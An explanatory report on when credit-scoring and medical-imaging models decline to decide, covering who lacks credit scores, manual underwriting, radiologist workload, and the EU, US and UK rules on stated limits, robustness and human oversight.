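In lending, the people a model declines to score are disproportionately young, poor, Black or Hispanic. Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara (2015), in *Data Point*, estimated who lacked a credit score in the United States in 2010. More than 80% of people aged 18 or 19 had none, compared with under 40% of those aged 20 to 24. The share rose again after 60. More than half of stale records belonged to people aged 25 to 50.

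| Adults in 2010 | No credit record | Record without a score | No score in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income neighbourhoods | almost 30% | about 15% | about 45% |
| Upper-income neighbourhoods | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Black | 15% | 13% | 28% |
| Hispanic | 15% | 12% | 27% |
| White | 9% | 7% | 16% |

The figures for Asian adults were almost the same as those for White adults. Credit records don't include race, so Brevoort and colleagues assumed that people without scores had the same racial mix as their neighbours of the same age. If a neighbourhood had 100 people without records in some age group, and 15% of residents of that age were Black, they counted 15 of the 100 as Black. This method probably understates the gap, because Black residents may also be more likely than their White neighbours to lack a record.

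These estimates predate the CFPB's 2025 correction, which moved many people from "no credit record" to "record without a score". Kambara and Luce corrected only the national totals and left differences between groups for later work. But the correction only slightly changed the share of all adults without a score, from 19.3% to 18.4%, so the last column of the table is probably more reliable than the two before it. That share had fallen to 12.5% by 2020, but it is unclear how much it fell in each group.

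Lacking a credit score can also make it harder to get one. Brevoort and colleagues found that many lenders refuse applicants without scores, or accept them only in narrow circumstances. A 19-year-old whom lenders refuse cannot build a record of repayments. Borrowing from payday lenders usually doesn't build one either, because they generally don't report to the credit bureaus.

### Whether manual underwriting helps

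Applicants without a traditional credit report can still be considered for a mortgage backed by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to many buyers with small deposits or weak credit. The FHA tells lenders in its handbook, quoted in Inman's *Expanding mortgage loans to consumers without a credit score* (2015), to underwrite these applications manually. The lender then has to put together a credit history from other sources.

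Fannie Mae's software can assess some borrowers who have no credit score. Under Fannie Mae's *Eligibility Requirements for Loans with Nontraditional Credit* (2025), an application that the software doesn't approve may get a better result if the borrower supplies a report covering 12 months of bank-account or other asset data. Some loans that the software still doesn't approve may qualify for manual underwriting.

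Few borrowers complete either route. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that under 0.1% of the mortgages Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought in fiscal years 2016 to 2020 went to borrowers without scores. That share is tiny given that about one adult in eight had no score in 2020, but it isn't a refusal rate, because many people without scores are teenagers or retirees who don't want a mortgage.

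The best evidence on what manual review achieves comes from borrowers with low credit scores. Until August 2016, the FHA required manual underwriting for applicants with credit scores below 620 and debt payments above 43% of their income. It then let software approve them directly. In *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, Gao, Yi and Zhang compared these applicants with borrowers unaffected by the change.

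The number of loans to borrowers with low scores rose by 10.3%. Their delinquency rates did not rise detectably compared with those of similar borrowers, even in areas where unemployment increased most. Manual underwriting had therefore mostly rejected people who would have repaid about as well as the comparable borrowers it approved. Rejection rates also fell within individual lenders, so the growth did not come only from new lenders.

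Gao and colleagues suggest that lenders had feared government lawsuits over loans that went bad, and felt safer relying on FHA-approved software. If so, some applicants lost out because approval by a human underwriter exposed the lender to more blame, whatever the underwriter thought of the application.

The change had a cost for other borrowers. People with low scores and heavy debts made up a larger share of FHA loans, which raised the average delinquency rate by about 1.6% of its previous level. Gao and colleagues estimate that the FHA could cover this by adding 0.0182 percentage points to its annual insurance premium, or about $36 a year on a $200,000 loan. *Manual Underwriting for Higher-Risk FHA Loans* (Brooks, 2019) reports that in March 2019 lenders were again ordered to manually underwrite applicants with low scores and high debts, to limit credit risk.

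Removing the manual requirement helped some borrowers more than others. Lending rose by 11% for White borrowers and 1% for Black borrowers, and by 14% for high-income borrowers and 4% for low-income borrowers. Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of the racial difference to lenders' approvals and the rest to differences in demand, which may reflect a lack of savings or information.

These findings are only indirect evidence about people with no credit score. A lender already learns something from a low score, so an underwriter may add little to it. For someone with no score, ten years of rent receipts could be the best evidence available. Gao and colleagues did not measure how often borrowers without scores default after manual underwriting.

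### Hiding the score or showing it with a warning

A lender can also use abstention to decide which scores its staff may see. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares hiding an uncertain prediction from a loan officer with showing it beside a yellow warning flag. If the lender hides it, two equally creditworthy applicants can go through different processes because the model was trained on data from fewer people like one of them. That applicant waits longer, and the outcome depends more on which officer reads the file. The officer also loses whatever information the uncertain prediction contained.

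Flagging an uncertain prediction avoids these problems but creates others. If the model predicts that an applicant will repay, an officer who treats the flag as a sign of danger may refuse a loan that the model alone would have granted. This would happen most often in groups that get the most flags. If the model predicts default, an officer who understands why the applicant's file is thin could approve a good applicant whom the model alone would have rejected.

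Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such rescues are common. They cite work by Angelova and colleagues in which most people who overrode a model did no better than chance or favoured groups that were already better off. A small minority improved on the model, but nobody can reliably identify them beforehand. Sargeant and colleagues still prefer the flag, though they concede that its effect on the quality of decisions is uncertain.

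Some of the uncertainty may be artificial, since a developer can create it deliberately, as Rabanser showed. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes an audit for this. If a lender's model gives only 60% confidence to predictions that are right 95% of the time, the mismatch suggests tampering. A cryptographic proof lets the auditor confirm, without seeing the model, that the lender ran the check on the one it really uses. The auditor's test data must include enough people from the targeted group, or the mismatch won't appear. A lender that hasn't tampered with its model can pass the audit and still turn away many good applicants, because scores are less precise for applicants with little credit history.

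### The radiologists who receive the rest

When a radiology model declines a scan, the burden falls first on the people who read it. The software in the Dutch mammography study read 38% of examinations in place of radiologists, but these were the clear ones. If a clear examination takes half as long to read as a doubtful one, removing them saves only about 24% of the radiologists' time.

If the department then cuts too many staff, women whose mammograms still need a radiologist could get their results later than the others. These are more often younger women with dense breasts.

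A small change in the threshold for declining a scan can cause long delays when radiologists have no spare time. Suppose a department receives 1,000 scans a day, and its radiologists can read 100 declined scans a day. If a more cautious threshold raises the share of declined scans from 10% to 11%, the backlog grows by 10 scans a day. After 30 days, 300 scans are waiting, and a patient whose scan is newly declined waits about three days for it to be read.

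Tired radiologists can also burden healthy women with unnecessary recalls. If the software referred 1,000 mammograms from healthy women, the radiologists in the study that Mou and colleagues cite would wrongly recall 173 of them in the early morning and 283 in the late morning.

Simulations often leave these problems out. Zhang and colleagues tested their system with simulated clinicians who were generally set to be about three percentage points more accurate than the basic model, and who were right 95% of the time on chest X-rays. Their mistakes were random, so they were as accurate on difficult scans as on easy ones, and they never kept a patient waiting. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a simplification for comparing methods. The simulation cannot test cases where the reader is no better than the software and the patient waits without getting a more accurate reading.

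The delay is most dangerous when no reader is available. If software declines a head scan at two in the morning and the scan joins the ordinary queue, a patient with bleeding in the brain may wait until the day shift. A department that lets software decline scans therefore needs to decide who will read them at night and how to alert that person.

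## What regulators require

The main European, American and British rules on medical software and credit scoring contain many requirements for companies to state a model's general limits, for example by saying in the instructions that a skin-lesion classifier is not for children. But none of the binding rules clearly requires companies to build software that recognizes and refuses each case outside those limits, such as a photograph of a child's mole.

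### Stated limits and human oversight in the AI Act

Most of the requirements in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, and AI medical devices that need approval from an outside assessor. The provider, the company that develops the system, has some of the duties, and the deployer, such as the bank or hospital that uses it, has others.

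The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. When appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance on particular groups and specify what input data it needs. The maker of the software in the Swiss mammography study would therefore have to mention Philips machines once it knew that they lowered the scores. But Article 13 doesn't require the warning to appear beside each score, so a radiologist who saw a score of 3 for a woman imaged on a Philips machine would have to remember the warning.

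Providers must also design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation" and to stop the system.

The power to disregard an output helps only someone who has a reason to use it. A radiologist who knows that a head scan belongs to a child can ignore software built for adults, but a loan officer who sees a score of 720 may have no sign that the applicant is unlike anyone in the training data. A provider could add a test that flags unfamiliar cases, which would be a good way to help staff detect anomalies. But the Act requires only help that is "appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that training and clear instructions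 are enough.

Under Article 26, deployers who control the input data must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. A bank could breach this duty by using a consumer score on a group of borrowers the score wasn't designed for. But the duty concerns the data the bank supplies, and doesn't require the software to flag an unusual individual file.

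### How robust a system has to be

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) connects this to what machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, where new data differ from the training data. One of its examples is a hospital whose images look different after it upgrades its X-ray machine.

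On this reading, a provider must address the problem of new scanners but can choose how, for example by training on images from more machines or by making the software abstain. Under Article 15, robustness measures "may" include backup and fail-safe plans, but need not. The Act also accepts that some risk will remain and takes into account what is technically possible.

A model can do well on a common measure of robustness and still be poor at abstaining. Nolte and colleagues explain that researchers often call a model robust if its accuracy on changed data is close to its accuracy on ordinary data. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of scans from familiar machines and 85% of scans from a new one. The five-point difference is small, but it doesn't show whether the model gave low confidence or 99% confidence to the 15% it got wrong.

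The Act lets the provider choose the accuracy measure, and a system can look more robust on one measure than on another. Nolte and colleagues want technical standards to settle which measure to use. They also argue that Article 15 applies to each component of a system, including the software that processes inputs before the model runs. Article 15 would then cover checks like DERM's tests for dark or blurred photographs.

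The Act comes closest to abstention in its preamble, where *Recital 75* describes a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it operates "outside certain predetermined boundaries". This is essentially an eligibility rule that the software enforces. But recitals explain the reasons for a law and are not strictly binding, and this one offers the mechanism only as one possible solution.

Spain's AI supervisor is stricter. AESIA (2025) advises providers that a high-risk system must be able to detect when it is operating outside the domain set by its intended purpose. It also recommends that a system alert the people responsible when its robustness is compromised, and shut down if they don't respond in time. A hospital that followed this advice would need to plan who reads the scans after a shutdown.

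AESIA illustrates its advice with a system that recommends employees for promotion. The company worries that the system will be unfair to people it has little information about, so the system lists everyone with less information than average and alerts staff to collect what is missing. A lender could do something similar for applicants with little credit history. "Less than average" is a crude test, since it could easily flag half of all employees, but it at least identifies individual cases. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the EU amended the Act.

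Article 15 also requires systems that keep learning after they go on sale to limit feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Credit models have such a loop, because the lender never sees how rejected applicants would have repaid. Nolte and colleagues read the provision as covering only models that update themselves continuously, but they think other providers may still have to deal with feedback loops to maintain the required accuracy. A lender that refits its model once a year may therefore have to limit feedback loops too, though the Act doesn't settle this.

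### When the AI Act's duties begin

None of these duties applies to credit scoring or medical devices yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them from the original general date of 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices and other regulated products to a lighter regime, but the final amendment moved only machinery.

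The missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company that follows an approved European standard can presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. AESIA expects the main standard for accuracy and robustness to be prEN 18229-2, which is still a draft according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The Commission had wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that standards were available. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, so the duties could take effect before the standards are ready.

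Many existing products will also be exempt at first. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Orrick notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a skin classifier sold to private clinics in early 2028 could stay exempt for much longer. The exemption might discourage improvements, because adding a detector for unfamiliar lesions could count as a significant change.

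### What older EU law already requires

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, the manufacturer defines a device's intended purpose. The instructions must specify which patients and conditions the device is for and when not to use it. Manufacturers of diagnostic devices must also state the limits of the devices' accuracy.

The strongest existing argument for building limits into software comes from another of the regulation's rules, which requires manufacturers to reduce risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, in a set order. They start with safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and use warnings for the risks that remain. A manufacturer can easily foresee that a busy hospital will send a child's head scan to software meant for adults, so an automatic age check would rank above a warning in the manual, at least where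 the scan file records the patient's age. But a manufacturer can hardly build a specific check for a disease it hasn't foreseen.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers credit scores, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even when a lender relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision.

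In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to companies that calculate credit scores but don't lend. A bank had refused a woman in Germany a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a bank could have an employee approve whatever the score suggested, and neither company would be answerable under Article 22.

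In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what applicants may learn about automated credit decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data was used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A company could explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome. If it claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

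The two rulings help people with unusual files more than any rule about detection does, because the right to a human review doesn't depend on the model flagging the file as unusual. But the applicant has to ask for the review, and someone whose score is too high has no reason to. Someone with a low score can't tell whether it reflects real risk or a history that was rare in the model's training data, and the explanation may not help. An applicant might learn that two more years of credit history would have raised the score by 40 points, but not whether the training data included enough similar borrowers to estimate the score reliably.

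### How the FDA fixes a device's intended use

In the United States, the FDA authorizes a medical device for particular patients, users and purposes. On 12 January 2024 it authorized DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines white light on a skin lesion and analyses the light that scatters back. The device is meant to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient to one. The FDA's summary of the decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *DermaSensor*, sets out detailed limits.

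| | Authorized use | Excluded or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Aged 40 and over | Under 40 |
| Lesions | Already suspicious, and suggestive of melanoma or one of the two common carcinomas | Rarer skin cancers; lesions that are recurrent, metastatic or already biopsied |
| Place on the body | Most skin | Palms, soles, ears, genitals, mucous membranes, under the nails, near the eye; scars, tattoos, sunburnt or hairy skin |
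| Role | One part of a doctor's assessment | Screening, or use as the only basis for a diagnosis |

The age limit fits the evidence. In the main study, DermaSensor flagged 37 of 41 melanomas and severely atypical moles in patients aged 40 and over, but only 5 of 7 in younger patients. The evidence was also thin for patients with the three darkest skin types, who had 12 such lesions. The device flagged 10 of them and primary care doctors flagged 8, but with so few cases, the device's true sensitivity in this group could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. The FDA still allowed the device to be used on these patients, but it advised doctors to base referrals for their suspicious pigmented lesions mainly on clinical concern, and required the company to test the device further after it went on sale, as The Hospitalist reports.

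The FDA's summary of DermaSensor describes only two results, "Monitor" and "Investigate Further", with none for a lesion the device can't assess. The doctor must therefore recognize a possible Merkel cell carcinoma and decide not to use the device on it. This is a lot to expect of someone who uses the device because they are not a skin specialist.

When DermaSensor returns "Investigate Further", it also displays a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the lesion's signal resembles those of malignant lesions. In the main study, 61% of the lesions that scored 10 were malignant, compared with 6% of those that scored 1. The score helps clinicians judge how urgent a referral is, but it doesn't measure how similar the lesion is to the training data. A score of 1 could come from an ordinary harmless lesion or from one unlike any in that data.

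DermaSensor returned "Investigate Further" for 1,288 of the 1,579 lesions in the study (82%), so many unfamiliar lesions would probably get that result too. Of the 291 it labelled "Monitor", 10 were cancers or severely atypical moles. Its specificity was only 20.7%, which the FDA accepted because a missed cancer is much worse than a needless referral. The study's target was a sum of sensitivity and specificity above 100%, which any device that does better than chance would meet. DermaSensor also had to be more sensitive than the doctors, and it was (95.5% versus 83.0%).

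These limits apply more to the company than to doctors. DermaSensor's maker can't market the device for children or for screening without going back to the FDA, but American law generally lets doctors use an authorized device in other ways. The authorization alone would not prevent a doctor from using it on a 30-year-old.

The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026) has since set rules for similar devices used by dermatologists. The rules took effect on 24 April 2026 and list the risk that someone will use a device on the wrong patients, the wrong part of the body or images from incompatible hardware. Companies must reduce this risk through testing and labelling. For instance, they must test the software with specific cameras or sensors, describe the patients whose data trained it, and name any groups for whom they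 haven't validated it.

Companies must also show that the device catches at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, or give a clinical reason for accepting less. This is a strict test, but it covers only the intended patients. A device could catch 95% of melanomas in that group and still give confident answers about lesions it was never meant to assess. In explaining how companies should reduce misuse, the FDA doesn't require the device itself to detect it.

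Most members of the FDA's advisory panel thought the agency needed more information about how such devices perform in practice before it relaxed their classification. The FDA disagreed, partly because a dermatologist makes the final decision. But it added requirements for testing across patients' ages, body sites and skin types, and for monitoring after sale unless the earlier evidence makes monitoring unnecessary.

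### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

The FDA published broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The 67-page document covers a product's whole life, from its data to its user interface (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The FDA recommends that companies describe any quality checks they apply to the data before the model runs and report how precise their test results are, for example with confidence intervals.

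A confidence interval of this kind describes the device's average performance. If a study finds a sensitivity of 95% with an interval from 92% to 98%, the interval shows how much chance could have affected the figure, but not how sure the model is about the next patient. A company could follow both recommendations with a simple check for blurred images and no test for unfamiliar diseases.

As of April 2026, the FDA still planned to finalise the guidance, according to remarks by Michelle Tarver, the head of its device centre, reported by MedTech Dive. The guidance is on the agency's "B-list" of documents it intends to publish if resources permit. Even the final version would contain recommendations rather than binding rules.

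### What happened to the 1997 warning to banks

The OCC (1997), the agency that supervises national banks in the United States, reported that some banks were applying credit scores to products, groups of applicants or areas for which developers had not designed them, without checking whether the scores worked for those uses. It told its examiners to raise the problem with banks and follow up where they needed to improve.

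The warning required banks to know whom a model was built for and to test it before using it on anyone else. It would have applied to a lender that bought a score built on people with long credit files and used it on people with thin ones. Because the warning concerned groups, it didn't require scores to flag individual applicants as unusual.

In its news release, the OCC (1997) also warned that excessive overrides could undermine a model, and advised banks to set clear rules on who may override a score and when. The AI Act differs in emphasis, requiring that staff be free to disregard any output. A bank can combine the two approaches by letting staff override scores for stated reasons, such as a very thin credit file, and then checking how those loans turn out.

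On 17 April 2026 the OCC withdrew the 1997 bulletin and the general guidance on models that it and the Federal Reserve had used since 2011, known at the Fed as SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the withdrawn documents. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, still warns banks that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. It suggests that they consider further analysis and review their controls first.

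The supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the new guidance, which sets no enforceable standards. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so many smaller lenders may pay it little attention.

The guidance also excludes simple rules with no statistical theory behind them. A bank's own rule against scoring anyone with less than six months of credit history would therefore probably not count as a model, although the score itself would. The guidance leaves out generative AI because the supervisors consider it too new and fast-changing. The OCC and the other supervisors plan to ask for public comment on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

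In American lending, the clearest requirement to respect a model's limits comes from Fannie Mae, which is a buyer of loans rather than a supervisor. It requires manual underwriting when its Desktop Underwriter software returns "Out of Scope".

### Whether "insufficient credit history" is a good enough reason

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to explain refusals. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

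A thin credit file can be a sufficient explanation for refusing credit. The sample form attached to Regulation B includes "limited credit experience" and "no credit file", so "insufficient credit history" should be acceptable if it is true and was one of the main reasons. If the lender has a rule that automatically refuses applicants with thin files, it must disclose the factor that triggered the rule.

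The phrase would be misleading for many other unfamiliar applicants. The borrower with 54 mortgages or other property loans in Chen's experiment, for example, had plenty of credit history. A lender that refused the application would have to name the factors that counted against it, such as the number of these loans. This could be difficult if the lender used a test based on distance in a network's feature space, because the distance may depend on hundreds of features.

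The CFPB, which administers Regulation B, addressed this problem in two circulars. In 2022 it warned lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that they can't pick the nearest reason on the sample form if it isn't the real one. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that a circular is still in force before relying on it. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies even if the circulars are withdrawn.

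Sending an application to manual underwriting is not a refusal, so a lender doesn't have to explain why the model did not score it. But the referral does not pause the 30-day deadline for a decision. If the lender waits three weeks for an underwriter, it has about nine days left to collect rent receipts or bank statements and decide. A lender with too few underwriters may find it easier to refuse the applicant and cite a limited credit history, which Regulation B allows as long as the reason is accurate.

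### NICE and the MHRA in Britain

Two British bodies share responsibility for medical software. One of them, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), enforces the law on which devices companies may sell. As elsewhere, the manufacturer declares a device's intended purpose and has to show that the device is safe and works for that purpose. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have also had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Like an eligibility rule added after a failure, this monitoring cannot protect the first patients affected.

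NICE can attach conditions when it recommends a device to the NHS, such as the clinician's review for DERM patients with black or brown skin. Staff can identify these patients beforehand, so the condition doesn't rely on DERM to detect anything. NICE's conditions are recommendations, though, and a hospital would not break device law just by ignoring them.

### Fixed duties or flexible ones

People who want fixed duties can point out that a hospital or applicant usually can't inspect a model. If providers must only be "as resilient as possible", they can choose the measure on which their product looks best. In an assessment of the AI Act that Nolte and colleagues cite, the European Commission similarly argued that good companies would make sure their products work anyway, but the rules force weaker ones to improve. Flexibility can also leave very little to enforce. Since the American banking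 guidance changed, a bank can ignore its advice on intended use without breaking any standard in it.

Fixed duties work best when the limit depends on something software can read directly, such as a patient's age in a scan file or the date of a borrower's first account. A regulator could require software to block cases outside those limits, or at least mark them "not assessed". An inspector could check this in an afternoon by submitting a few unsuitable files.

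The argument for flexibility is much stronger for unforeseen cases. The theorems on detection show that no test can recognize every kind of unfamiliar case, so a law that demanded this would be impossible to obey. If a law instead required tests to catch a fixed share, such as 90%, a provider could comply by choosing easy examples. RF-Deep, for instance, would meet such a target easily on abdominal scans but not on chest scans from a collection it had not trained on. A strict target could also produce so many false flags that staff start ignoring them.

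The right level of caution also depends on what the software does. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting requirements for robustness and human oversight to how severe and uncertain the risks are. Software that discharges patients without a clinician's review would need stronger safeguards than software that only changes the order in which radiologists read scans. American bank supervisors similarly argue that controls should fit a bank's size and complexity, since those that suit a large bank may not suit a small one.

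The two approaches can be combined. The FDA's 90% sensitivity requirement for skin devices is a fixed number, but companies can justify a lower one. A rule on unfamiliar cases could similarly require every provider to enforce the limits that software can check, and to publish how often its product fails to detect several named kinds of unfamiliar case. Providers could choose their own methods, and hospitals could compare the results. This would still not protect a patient with a disease that nobody had tested the product on, but buyers would learn much more than they do from a general statement of limits.

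The table sets out the main duties and their legal force.

| Sector | Duty | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU credit scoring | State limits, allow human oversight, make the system robust (AI Act) | Binding, with exemptions for existing systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU medical AI | The same duties under the AI Act | Binding, with exemptions for existing systems | From 2 August 2028 |
| EU medical devices | Define the intended purpose and reduce foreseeable misuse, by design first | Binding | Since May 2021 |
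| EU automated credit decisions | Offer human intervention where Article 22 of the GDPR requires it, and explain the result | Binding | Since May 2018; rulings in 2023 and 2025 |
| US skin devices for dermatologists | Test on intended patients and label the limits | Binding on manufacturers | Since 24 April 2026 |
| US AI-enabled devices generally | Describe input checks and the precision of test results | Draft recommendations | January 2025 |
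| US banks | Consider further analysis before using a model beyond its purpose | No enforceable standard | Since 17 April 2026 |
| US lenders | Give specific reasons for refusing credit | Binding | In force |
| UK medical devices | Monitor devices in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA | Binding on manufacturers | Stricter since June 2025 |
| NHS use of DERM | Collect evidence and follow NICE's conditions | Recommendation | Three years from 2025 |
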